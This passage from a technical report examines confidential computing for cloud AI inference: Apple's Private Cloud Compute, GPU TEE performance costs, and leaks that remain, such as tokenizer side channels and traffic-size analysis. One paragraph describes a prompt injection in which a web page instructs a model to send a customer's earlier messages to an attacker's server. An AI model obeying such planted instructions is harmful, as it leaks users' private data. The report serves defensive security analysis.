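issuer signs:           (m × r^e)^d  =  m^d × r       mod n
device divides by r:    m^d                           mod n
```

The result is a valid signature on m. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, but a toy example with n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7 shows the steps. A device with m = 4 and r = 2 sends 4 × 2³ = 32. The issuer computes 32 to the seventh power, which leaves the remainder 32 when divided by 33. The device divides by 2 to get 16, and anyone can confirm that 16 cubed leaves the remainder 4. The issuer saw only the number 32, so when someone later presents the token 4 with the signature 16, the issuer cannot tell which device it came from.

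Requests go through an Oblivious HTTP relay run by another company, because a credential would achieve little if the load balancer could see the device's internet address. The relay can see the address but not the contents, and it forwards the request to Apple without the address. An attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer to direct traffic by address.

Encrypting each request for only a few servers limits what a compromised server can read. Suppose one of 1,000 servers is compromised, and devices encrypt each request for ten servers chosen at random. The compromised server can decrypt about 1% of requests. If someone makes 100 requests, there is a 63% chance that it can decrypt at least one (1 − 0.99^100). The attacker can therefore expect to decrypt some requests from frequent users, but can't choose which users.

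Users also lose anonymity when the prompt identifies them. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a security firm's review of the 2024 announcement, points out that a service can strip personal information from the metadata but hardly from the text the model has to read. For example, a message asking for help with a letter signed by a named person is not anonymous to the server that processes it.

### What outsiders can inspect

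Apple promised to publish a software image of every production version of PCC, including the operating system. Each version's measurement enters the log first, and Apple publishes the software within 90 days or once relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner. Until then, devices can send prompts to a version that outside researchers have not examined, although the log prevents Apple from later denying that it released that version.

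In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced a detailed security guide and a Virtual Research Environment, which runs slightly modified PCC software in a virtual machine on a researcher's Mac. Researchers can check the log, send prompts to demonstration models and alter the software to see the effect. Apple also released source code for some components, including the one that checks attestations on users' devices and the one that filters logs on the servers. It offered up to $1 million for the most serious vulnerabilities.

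An outside researcher used the environment to find a flaw in the software that prepares PCC servers for use, and received $150,000, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). The case supports Apple's decision to open the system to researchers. Attestation would not have revealed the flaw because it was in Apple's own approved software.

Inspecting software cannot reveal whether someone tampered with a server before it reached the data center. Apple photographs the components at high resolution during manufacturing, seals each server with a tamper switch and checks it again on arrival, while an outside observer monitors the process. Ernst & Young audits the controls over this preparation and over the servers' ongoing verification. *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers the year through April 2026, and Apple publishes an updated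 report every quarter. Ernst & Young gives no assurance about the AI services that run on the servers.

### Trail of Bits' criticisms and Apple's later steps

Trail of Bits called the design excellent as conventional security, but raised several objections based on the announcement alone:

| Criticism in 2024 | What Apple did later |
|---|---|
| Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, so attestation gives users only limited assurance | It commissioned audits of how it prepares the servers. The version on Google Cloud also uses other companies' hardware |
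| Outsiders did not know how much code they could examine or what the logs contained | It released the research environment and some source code, including the log filter |
| Apple's GPUs had less testing in AI services than NVIDIA's, and one known flaw still affected its M2 chips | It offered rewards for PCC vulnerabilities, including those that expose user data |
| Stateless processing would be impossible if Apple also used PCC to train models, because training stores information in the weights | Its 2026 announcement again describes PCC as a system for inference and keeps statelessness as a requirement |

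The objection about keys is the hardest to answer. In the original system, Apple makes the chips, certifies their keys, writes the server software and operates the data centers. It also writes the software on the user's device that decides whether to accept a server. Users therefore have to trust Apple not to misuse these powers together. Publishing the server software and its measurements makes misconduct easier to discover, but the device could still accept a false attestation made with Apple's own keys.

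Trail of Bits also questioned Apple's defense against targeting. Apple says outsiders can audit the load balancer's choices statistically, but Trail of Bits replied that an attacker who controlled both a server and the load balancer should be able to fake the statistics unless the auditors collected their data at the network level.

### The extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centers. Apple's newest models, built using technology from Google's Gemini, needed more computing power for complex reasoning and for tasks that involve using other software. PCC's five requirements stayed the same. The new servers use Intel TDX, NVIDIA's GPU confidential mode, and Google's Titan chip, a separate hardware root of trust that checks the machine and its startup process.

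To keep Google out, Apple uses TDX but also includes the host in the trusted computing base and attests both the host and the guest. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, report that Apple and Google developed an open-source host system so that outsiders could inspect it. To spy on a guest from the host through a side channel, an attacker would then first have to get unapproved software past the host's attestation or exploit a flaw in the approved software.

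#### Two roots of trust

For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. If a device accepted a server based only on an Intel quote, anyone with a stolen Intel attestation key could impersonate a trusted server. With a second root, such as Google's Titan chip, the attacker would also need to forge or obtain matching evidence from that chip.

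Two roots of trust help only if one can fail without the other. An attacker with physical control of a server might attack both chips, and a bug in the approved software would affect the server however many chips had measured it. Google makes Titan and operates the data center, so Titan provides little protection against Google itself. That protection depends more on Intel's root and, for the GPU, NVIDIA's.

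#### A ledger of hardware

Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in PCC. Without the ledger, an attacker could buy a genuine processor, extract its key in a laboratory and use the key to sign false reports. If verification requires the processor to be on the ledger, those reports fail, and the attacker would have to attack a machine inside the fleet or get a compromised one added to the ledger. Because nobody can silently remove an entry, investigators can later see which machines the service trusted.

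#### Keys in a separate virtual machine

PCC on Google Cloud keeps its attested keys in a dedicated confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input directly. Another process reads the incoming network data. The system also frequently restarts the inference software that several requests share.

This separation protects against a malicious request that exploits a bug in the program that reads it. The attacker might take over that program and see data passing through it, but they cannot copy the key from the other virtual machine's memory. They might still be able to ask that virtual machine to use the key, but only until the system restarts the compromised program. If they had a copy of the key, they could keep using it elsewhere after the restart.

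#### Which protections were active?

Apple launched the service as a preview and said that it would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer, but did not specify which were active at the start. NVIDIA wrote in June that PCC was already using its GPUs in confidential mode. It is unclear from the announcements when devices began to enforce the hardware ledger or the requirement for two roots of trust.

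In July, InfoQ (2026) still described the service as a preview, with an updated security guide planned for later in the year. Its regions and capacity were not public. Apple also continues to run PCC on its own chips, so a request's protections can depend on where Apple sends it. Christoffel (2026) reports in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google Cloud* that Apple added a notice in July for features that use Google's servers.

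### Comparing services

At the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026, Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, proposed four levels for cloud AI. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports them as follows:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provider relies mainly on policies |
| 1 | Inference runs in a sealed, auditable environment with measured boot and tamper-resistant logs |
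| 2 | The service adds public transparency, anonymous access and protection against targeting |
| 3 | The service adds defenses against advanced side channels and tampering in the hardware supply chain, and reduces trust in the cloud provider |

Apple wrote the scale on which its full PCC design ranks highest, so the ranking is not independent. The scale still shows which protections a service called "confidential" can lack. By its criteria, *C8s* has the attested environment of Level 1. It optionally supports an anonymizing relay, but it lacks a complete public log and excludes the attacks that define Level 3.

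Meta's Private Processing handles features such as summaries of WhatsApp messages, and is designed to hide those messages from both the cloud provider and Meta. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the large services that now run on processor and GPU TEEs, along with systems from Microsoft and Google. The relay weakness that Sardar and colleagues reported in Meta's service shows why knowing that two services use TEEs is not enough to compare them. Both may use attested GPUs while only one ties its evidence securely to the customer's connection.

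### Who performs the check?

Apple's software on an iPhone checks the servers automatically and withholds the request if the check fails, so the user doesn't read an attestation report. This protects people who have never heard of attestation, provided that the software performs the check as Apple claims and without errors. Users can later export a record of the requests that their phone sent to PCC, as SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* explains.

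Services that people use through a browser or a general programming interface have no such device software by default. In *C8s*, a client library performs the check. But the ingress also has an ordinary web certificate, so a program without the library can connect as it would to any website. A browser will show a secure connection even though nobody has checked the attestation report. If the provider's web page contains the checking code, a dishonest provider could send one user a page that skips the check.

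A company can instead run a proxy on its own network. Employees' programs send prompts to the proxy, which verifies the service's attestation before forwarding them. The company then maintains only one verifier and one allowlist, but the proxy can read every prompt. If the AI provider runs the proxy, the customer has to trust the provider again.

Independent companies can also verify the service. InfoQ reports that the certificate company DigiCert provides attestation for Google's confidential computing that does not depend on Google's verification. The customer's software still has to reject the service if DigiCert's result is missing.

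### Detecting misuse without reading prompts

AI providers usually look for misuse by scanning conversations and sometimes having staff read suspicious ones. A provider that cannot read prompts has to move the scanning inside the TEE, as another measured program. That program can examine a prompt and its answer and block the request without telling anyone outside. What else the provider can do depends on the signals it allows to leave:

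| What leaves the TEE | What the provider learns | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing about individual prompts | Let the software block a harmful request |
| A daily total of blocked requests | How often the filter acts | Notice a wave of attacks or a faulty filter |
| A warning attached to an account | That a certain customer sent a suspicious prompt | Suspend repeat offenders |
| The suspicious prompt | What the customer wrote | Have a person judge the case |

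Blocking individual requests misses attackers who split a harmful task into many innocent-looking questions. Detecting them requires a record of earlier requests, which conflicts with PCC's rule against keeping user data. PCC's credentials are also anonymous, so a server that finds a dangerous prompt can't flag the account that sent it. A provider could limit how many credentials each account receives, which slows mass misuse without revealing what anyone wrote. A service whose customers log in by name could flag accounts, but those customers would not be anonymous.

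Model owners face a similar problem with distillation, in which someone sends many prompts and trains a copy of the model on the answers. Each request may look harmless, and only the volume and pattern of requests reveal the distillation. *C8s* leaves this problem to the application because the hardware cannot distinguish distillation from normal use.

Even a one-bit warning can reveal a lot about a prompt, depending on what the filter checks for. A filter that checks whether a prompt describes how to make a weapon could, after a small change, check whether it mentions a certain politician. Twenty different yes-or-no warnings about one prompt could distinguish about a million possibilities. The customer therefore has to check the filter's program, model and rules, and the format of every message that can leave the TEE. If the provider can download new rules into a running server without changing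 its measurements, the customer cannot know what the warnings mean.

Restricting these signals also makes ordinary faults harder to notice. Trail of Bits warned that PCC's limited logs might prevent Apple's engineers from noticing that users' requests had drifted from the training data and that the model was performing worse. A misuse filter can deteriorate in the same way. The provider could test it on artificial prompts, but attackers will try to write prompts that those tests don't cover.

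## How much speed and money does the protection cost?

Confidential mode barely slows a GPU's own arithmetic. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, timed 96,000 consecutive matrix multiplications on an NVIDIA B300, a Blackwell GPU. Confidential mode raised the total time from 7.03 to 7.04 seconds. A firewall protects the GPU's memory, so the GPU does not have to decrypt data each time it computes.

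The protection slows processing when data or commands enter or leave the GPU, so the loss depends on the workload and the software. Measured losses on Blackwell range from almost nothing to more than a third of throughput (the number of tokens a server produces per second).

### Where the time goes

Data moving between the processor and the GPU passes through the encrypted staging buffer. On the B300, a program with one session could send the GPU 55 GB per second normally, but only 11 GB per second in confidential mode. On the similar B200, Asad and Grunseid found that only about one processor core at a time encrypts data for each GPU, so adding threads does not help. Yin and Wang reached 34 GB per second by running several programs at once, each with its own session. The slower link matters little once the weights are in the GPU's memory, because a chat service then sends and receives mostly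 short lists of tokens.

The processor also has to tell the GPU what to compute, and confidential mode encrypts these commands. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 microseconds for each submission in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. This gives a simple estimate:

```
added time per step = number of submissions × 12 microseconds
```

In each step, the model produces one new token for every request in the batch (the requests it processes together). Asad and Grunseid tested the formula with Qwen3.5-9B on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Each step needed about 185 submissions, so the formula predicts an extra 2.2 milliseconds per step. With a batch of eight, the measured time per step rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, and throughput fell by a third.

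A larger batch spreads the same extra time over more tokens. Software can also record a sequence of operations as a CUDA graph and submit it all at once. In a synthetic test with 181 operations per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long without a graph, but only 1.04 times as long with one.

Yin and Wang instead traced almost all of vLLM's slowdown to 1,138 small copies to the GPU, which took 1.39 milliseconds each, up from 0.03. They concluded that command submission was not the cause. The two studies used different models and GPUs, so each explanation could be right for its own tests. Either way, the remedy is to exchange data and commands with the GPU less often and in larger pieces.

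#### Lost overlap

Serving software normally copies the latest tokens out of the GPU while the GPU starts the next step. In confidential mode, the copy command makes the software wait until the copy finishes, so it cannot prepare the next step and the GPU sits idle.

Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown with Qwen3-8B on SGLang, another serving program, without special patches. With the protection on and 64 requests at once, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and throughput fell by 39%. The wait for the first token grew from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and the time for each later token grew from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds.

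Moving the waiting to a separate thread leaves the main program free to prepare the next step. Yin and Wang tried this and reached 92% of normal speed with 512 requests at once. They describe this as recovering 92% of the gap between confidential and normal mode, but by their own figures it recovered about half. A simpler remedy is to turn overlapping off. In their test of a 27-billion-parameter model on vLLM, this raised throughput in confidential mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 in normal mode.

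#### Encrypted links between GPUs

Asad and Grunseid found that encrypting the NVLink traffic between GPUs reduced the speed of large transfers by 11–18%. It also increased the time for a small write to another GPU from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

The slowdown depends on how the operator divides the model among the GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of every layer, and the GPUs must combine their results after each layer. This creates much more traffic between them than giving each GPU its own requests or its own parts of the model to run.

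### Which workloads suffer most

These causes suggest that a service will lose little speed if it keeps the weights on the GPU, handles many requests at once and writes long answers. The slowdown should be larger for small batches and for short answers from a model spread over many GPUs, and largest for workloads that keep moving large amounts of data between the processor and the GPU.

Yin and Wang's results on the B300 with vLLM's default settings mostly fit this pattern. A service receiving requests at a fixed, modest rate lost only 1.1% of throughput because the GPU had idle time. Ordinary models running at full load lost 13–14%. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, lost 25–28% because they needed more small exchanges per step.

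The worst case involved the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. When the server had to move this cache back from the processor's memory, the wait for the first token rose from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off overlapping reduced the wait to 413 milliseconds.

The percentage slowdown is larger on faster GPUs, because they shorten the computation but not the encrypted exchanges. The same workload slowed by about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell GPU, and by about 26% on a B300. Most of Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs, so they are better evidence for these large differences than for the exact percentages.

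### Independent tests and NVIDIA's 98%

Asad and Grunseid used a server with Intel TDX and eight B200 GPUs. They compared confidential and normal mode on the same machine, with the same disks and models:

| Model and software | GPUs | Requests at once | Tokens in / out | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SGLang without patches | 1 | 16–64 | Not given | 34–39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, no overlap in either mode | 1 | 16–64 | Not given | 1.7–2.8% |
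| Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | 1 | 1–32 | 1,024 / 256 | Within noise |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 4 | 32 | 1,024 / 2,048 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 8 | 32 | 1,024 / 2,048 | 2.8–3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang | 8 | 32 | 1,024 / 256 | 14.4% |

The last two rows differ mainly in the length of the answer. The GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and still gave 94% of the throughput, so an operator can save money by using no more GPUs than the model needs.

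Training involves much more communication between GPUs than inference does. Each training step for a 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs took 13% longer in confidential mode, and tuning the serving software does not remove this slowdown.

NVIDIA says that inference in confidential mode reaches "up to 98%" of normal performance. Its table for Qwen3.5-397B on a B300 system shows losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average of 3.9%, across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of requests. Only two of the 14 combinations reached 98%. NVIDIA lists the wait for the first token among its measurements but does not publish those results.

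NVIDIA's figures are broadly similar to Asad and Grunseid's for tuned software. Both sets of tests used a version of SGLang patched for confidential mode, whereas Yin and Wang measured larger losses with default settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang for Phala. Both companies are independent of NVIDIA, but as confidential computing companies they have an interest in the technology's success.

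Untuned software costs an operator more because it needs more GPUs. To do the work of 100 ordinary GPUs, a service that loses 3% needs about 103, and one that loses 39% needs 164. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode does not increase power use. The GPU in their Qwen3-8B test drew less power because it was often idle, but it also produced far fewer tokens, so their figures imply about 29% more energy per token.

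#### Earlier results on Hopper

Tests on NVIDIA's previous generation also gave a wide range of results. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested an H100 that switched repeatedly between models. Throughput was 45–70% higher with confidential computing off, mainly because with it on, each switch sent a new set of weights over the encrypted link.

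Schambach and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on an H200 with 128 input and 128 output tokens. Protection increased the time between tokens by 35–74%, with smaller increases at larger batch sizes.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested models loaded one at a time. Protection reduced throughput by 15% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and increased the wait for the first token by 22% and 28%, respectively. The paper suggests reserving 15–25% extra capacity for similar setups, then testing with the service's real traffic.

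### When a CPU is cheaper

A small model can also run on the main processor, inside a TEE and without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues compared the two options in 2025. They ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on Intel servers with two processors each, and Llama 2 7B on a rented H100 in confidential mode:

| TEE | Hardware used | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One processor | 4.8–6.2% |
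| Intel TDX | One processor | 5.5–10.7% |
| Intel TDX | Two processors | 12.1–23.8% |
| NVIDIA H100 with a confidential virtual machine | One GPU | 4.4–7.5% |

The one-processor tests used 1,024 input tokens and 128 output tokens, with a batch size of six to measure throughput and one to measure latency. Latency rose by less than 20%. Part of TDX's slowdown comes from running in a virtual machine, since an ordinary virtual machine was 1.8–5.4% slower than the bare server.

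Losses grew with two processors because the link between them is encrypted and because settings for which processor's memory to use had no effect under TDX. SGX had even higher overheads, up to 230%. The 70-billion-parameter model could not avoid this problem because it did not fit in one processor's memory.

The H100 was much faster, but it cost more to rent. Chrapek and colleagues calculated the price of a million tokens from Llama 2 7B, using Google Cloud's spot prices (discounted rates for spare capacity) for the Intel servers. With one request at a time, the confidential GPU cost up to 100% more per token than TDX, because most of the GPU's capacity went unused. TDX's cost advantage shrank as the batch grew and disappeared at 128 requests. Longer prompts also favored the GPU. At a batch size of four, doubling the prompt length turned the CPU's 86% cost advantage into a 10% disadvantage.

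A CPU can therefore be the cheaper choice for a small model that handles few requests and short prompts, such as an internal tool in one office. It is a poor choice for a busy chat service or a very large model. Intel supported the study and supplied hardware, and rental prices have probably changed since 2025, so a buyer should repeat the calculation with current prices.

### Costs that the benchmarks leave out

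#### Starting a server

Throughput tests usually begin after the server has started and loaded its model, so they leave out startup time. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) reports that a confidential virtual machine took about 8.3 seconds to boot, compared with 3.7 for an ordinary one. The extra work includes creating an encryption key, preparing encrypted memory and measuring the initial software.

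Attestation adds more time. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds to attest an Intel virtual machine and its H200, with the verifier on the same host and Intel's certificates already downloaded. A remote verifier would take longer. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds and attesting the model took 15.6, though reusing stored reports can avoid much of this delay. NVIDIA notes that attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it does not delay each prompt. In the *Trusted AI Agents* design, a customer who wants evidence about every prompt and answer would still wait about 0.2 seconds each time.

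#### Loading the weights

Loading can take much longer than attestation. In Yin and Wang's tests, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GiB model, onto a B300 in confidential mode. The encrypted link could transfer that much data in about six seconds at 11 GB per second, so most of the delay came from how the software used the link. A loader that opened several sessions in advance and sent data through them in parallel took 8.4 seconds.

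Data also has to reach the confidential virtual machine before it can go to the GPU. According to *CVM-Store* (2026), the machine's disk traffic passes through a shared buffer too, which adds copying and encryption. Checking the weights need not add much more time. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) reports a median of 6.2 seconds to load verified weights and 5.6 seconds to load them the ordinary way, a difference that could be due to chance.

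These delays have little effect on a service that loads one model and runs it for weeks. They matter more for a service that adds servers when demand rises, switches between models or has to recover quickly from a failure.

#### Diagnosing problems

Confidential mode also restricts diagnostic tools other than the performance counters. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiler could not trace work on the GPU and that the usual GPU timers could return negative values. Some serving programs use those timers to select the fastest version of an operation, so faulty readings can lead to a slow one being selected. The patched software uses a different clock.

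GPUs could also remain in a bad state after a test. One of Asad and Grunseid's early runs showed a 16% loss on a workload whose real loss was 2%, so they had to restart the system before each measurement. An operator who does not know this could buy extra GPUs when a restart would fix the problem.

#### Spreading a model over several servers

Network cards can normally read and write GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so data for another server has to pass through the processor first. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of about 3 GB per second for H100 servers, compared with 40 GB per second in normal mode. The slower transfer also makes it harder to use one group of servers for processing prompts and another for generating answers, a common way to make large services more efficient. Asad and Grunseid did not measure that effect.

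#### Updating the software

A confidential service cannot switch to faster software until its relying parties add the new version to their allowlists. Asad and Grunseid's largest gains came from patches that were not yet standard in the serving programs, so an operator who wants that speed has to maintain a modified version and get each release approved.

New hardware can also ship before the verification software supports it. Schambach and colleagues skipped the checks on some of the H200's measurements in their tests because their verifier did not recognize them. A commercial service would have to wait for the missing reference values or accept a weaker check. None of these studies measured how long such delays last or what they cost.

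## What remains exposed when the hardware works as designed?

A service can run on chips that work as designed, pass every check and still leak prompts or weights. Attestation identifies the code that a server loaded, but that code can still have bugs. Asad and colleagues give the example of a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for its data.

### Approved software that gives data away

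NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that confidential computing does not protect against vulnerable inference code or an application that logs its users' data. Even a well-meaning programmer might save failed requests for debugging, which would write customers' prompts to a log. If the auditors miss that code, the flawed program's hash goes on the allowlist.

Customer data can also leave through the tools the model uses. Suppose a customer pastes in a medical letter and asks for specialists nearby. The model writes a web search containing the diagnosis and the town, and the approved server sends it to a search company. Encryption protects the query in transit, but the search company can read it. An attacker can also plant instructions on a web page that the model will read, telling it to add the customer's earlier messages to a web address on the attacker's server and open that address.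 If the model follows the instructions, the messages appear in the attacker's server log. The attestation measurements stay the same, because the approved code allows the model to open web addresses.

Developers can reduce these risks by leaving out whatever the server does not need, such as a remote shell, plug-ins or a general-purpose logger. This also gives auditors less code to read. The guest can restrict which outside addresses it contacts, in case an audit misses a leak. If those restrictions and the list of permitted tools are part of the measured configuration, the customer can check them in the attestation report. A permitted tool can still receive private data, so the client software could also ask the customer before the server sends anything to a tool.

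### Attacks after the server has started

Taking over a running program does not change the measurements recorded when it loaded. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points to vulnerabilities in widely used machine-learning libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. An attacker could use such a vulnerability to replace the weights after the guest has hashed them, or to change the code that chooses between several models on one server.

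The EVOLVE system adds evidence about what happened during a request. Before deployment, a modified compiler changes the program so that a small monitor in the guest's measured firmware must approve most memory writes and any jump to an address calculated at run time. When a request arrives, the monitor stores the input and starts the chosen model. If other code tries to write to that model's output, the monitor changes a status flag from 1 to 0. The final Intel TDX report covers the input, the output and the flag, so the customer can reject an answer that other code may have altered.

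Requests took 1.07 times as long with a decision tree and 2.13 times as long with a small neural network. Both models are tiny compared with a language model, and the prototype monitors code on the CPU, whereas most of a language model's computation runs on the GPU.

#### WarpGuard

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extends run-time checks to the GPU, where programs can have buffer overflows too. Each thread stores a function's return address at a predictable distance from the function's data, so overlong input can overwrite that address and send the thread to code the attacker chooses.

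WarpGuard uses control-flow attestation. Before deployment, it maps every jump the program may legitimately make and adds code that records the jumps made at run time. A verifier then compares the recorded jumps with the map. Recording thousands of GPU threads separately would produce far too much data. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32 that normally execute the same instruction together, so one thread can record for the whole group.

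The system also records which GPU program the processor launched, from where in its code, and with how many threads. Otherwise an attacker could swap one genuine GPU program for another. In a robot, for example, the attacker could replace the obstacle detector with an approved model that usually reports no obstacle.

Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced a published overflow attack on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. The attack made a GPU program run a function that added 10 to a value instead of the one that added 1. Both functions belonged to the original program, so its hash stayed the same, but the verifier detected the forbidden jump between them.

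Eight image-processing models ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when WarpGuard recorded only the start of each function, and 15.5 to 120 times slower when it recorded every block of code. Most of the overhead came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code, and the researchers suggest adding tracing hardware to future GPUs.

The prototype also leaves much unchecked:

- It collects records from the main processor but does not verify them, and a person has to compare the GPU launches with the permitted ones.
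- It trusts the operating system and the GPU drivers, and the Jetson has no GPU confidential mode.
- It stores its records in GPU memory, where a hijacked program might alter them before they reach the verifier.
- It does not cover GPU code that frameworks such as PyTorch generate while running, or attacks that change only data on the GPU.

The test shows that a verifier can detect a hijacked GPU program, but the method is far from ready for a large language-model service. For now, operators have to rely on preventing exploits and limiting the damage. They can write more of the server in languages that prevent memory errors, keep decryption keys in a separate virtual machine, and restart exposed programs often, as Apple does.

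### Reading a prompt from memory accesses

Encryption hides the contents of a guest's memory, but the host can still learn which parts the guest uses. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) used this to recover prompts from a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX. The host temporarily blocks the guest's memory pages, so each access causes a fault that reveals the page. It then probes the processor's cache to find which 64-byte piece of the page the guest used.

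The attack targets the tokenizer, which usually splits a word into characters and then looks up which neighboring pieces to join. For the word "cat", it might look up "c", "a" and "t", then the pairs "c+a" and "a+t". If the next lookup is "ca+t", then "c" and "a" were joined first. The table stays at the same addresses while the server runs, so the host can send its own prompts to learn which address belongs to which entry. It can then recover the text of other prompts from the sequence of addresses.

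Lee and colleagues report that the reconstructed prompts were over 90% similar to the originals across several model families. Hornetz and colleagues tested three generations of Intel server processors, and all were vulnerable. GPU confidential mode does not help, because the tokenizer runs on the main processor. The host can also see other information, including unencrypted metadata on the GPU path and, on some AMD processors, patterns in the encrypted memory.

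Intel says in its security announcement *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels. AMD, in a similar notice also titled *TDXRay*, says the techniques are known and outside its threat model. Hornetz and colleagues object that such exclusions shift the burden to application developers, who lack practical tools for finding these leaks. Their objection is persuasive for AI services, since a standard tokenizer was enough to expose the prompt.

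#### Hiding the lookups

Lee and colleagues built OTRO, a tokenizer protected by oblivious RAM, which makes a program's memory accesses look the same whatever data it needs. OTRO stores the tokenizer's table in a secret random order and never reads the same position twice before reshuffling. If it needs an entry again, it gets the entry from a small store of recent ones and reads an unused dummy position in the table, so the host cannot recognize the repetition.

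Reshuffling is slow, but the tokenizer's table never changes, so OTRO can keep dozens of copies in different orders and reshuffle some while using others for lookups. It also divides long prompts into chunks so the GPU can process one while the CPU tokenizes the next.

OTRO was tested with four models on Intel TDX and an H100. A more conventional form of oblivious RAM had made the wait for the first token 3.1 times as long on average. With OTRO, three of the models took 1.8–2.1 times as long on 2,000-word prompts, where the whole wait was about 260 milliseconds. On 100,000-word prompts they were 2–4% faster than the unprotected version, but that comparison favors OTRO because the unprotected version did not overlap tokenizing with GPU work. The fourth model, Gemma-3-4B, still took 1.4–1.9 times as long on prompts over 16,000 words because the GPU processed text faster than OTRO could reshuffle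 its tables.

The length of the prompt still leaks. In a set of 20,000 prompts, knowing the length in bytes narrowed the possibilities to the equivalent of about 46. Knowing the number of table lookups too narrowed them to about three, so OTRO adds dummy lookups to bring the number back to about 46. A service can hide more by padding prompts to a few standard lengths. OTRO does not protect later steps, such as looking up each token's embedding in the model.

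Some timing leaks do not require control of the host. *Spill The Beans* (2025) describes earlier attacks on the KV cache. When a new prompt begins like an earlier one, the server can reuse stored results and answer faster. An attacker can therefore test a guess about the beginning of someone else's prompt by sending it and timing the reply. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this, but the server then has to repeat some computation.

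### What the size of an answer reveals

Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. The encryption used on these connections hides the text but not its length:

```
size of encrypted message = size of text + constant
```

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone watching the network could identify a conversation's topic from message sizes and timing. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions, and sent them to 28 models. They then trained classifiers to recognize the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic. They tested ordinary services rather than ones running in TEEs, but a TEE does not change the size or timing of the messages that leave it.

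McDonald and Bar Or scored each classifier by how well it ranked target conversations above the others, with 100% for a perfect ranking. In their table of results, the best classifier scored above 98% for 12 models, though they put the number at 17.

The researchers also projected that if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering, an observer could find 20% of those conversations without a false alarm for 17 models. This projection is much less certain than the scores. At that ratio, a single false alarm per 10,000 unrelated conversations would mean that only about 17% of the flagged conversations concerned money laundering. A test with fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions cannot rule out that false-alarm rate. The researchers advise caution, though they also found that attacks improved with more training data.

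They tested three countermeasures on versions of GPT-4o mini, a model on which the attack was hard to stop:

| Countermeasure | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in bursts |
| Insert false messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

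These reductions matter when the topic is rare, even though they look small. One unprotected service scored 93.4%, close to the results after padding. For that service, the projection is that if an observer flagged enough conversations to find 10% of those on the target topic, only 2.3% of the flagged conversations would be on that topic. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), the company's account of the study, reports that OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft have added protections. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk on Azure. That seems reasonable for the attack it tested, but an observer who follows one person through many conversations would have more evidence.

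A service could protect customers better by sending the whole answer at once, padded to one of a few fixed lengths, but customers would wait longer to start reading.

### Learning about the weights from answers

A TEE cannot hide a model's answers from the customer who asked for them, and those answers contain information about the weights. In its last step, a typical language model multiplies a matrix of weights, W, by a list of internal numbers, h, to give every possible next token a score:

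```
scores = W × h
```

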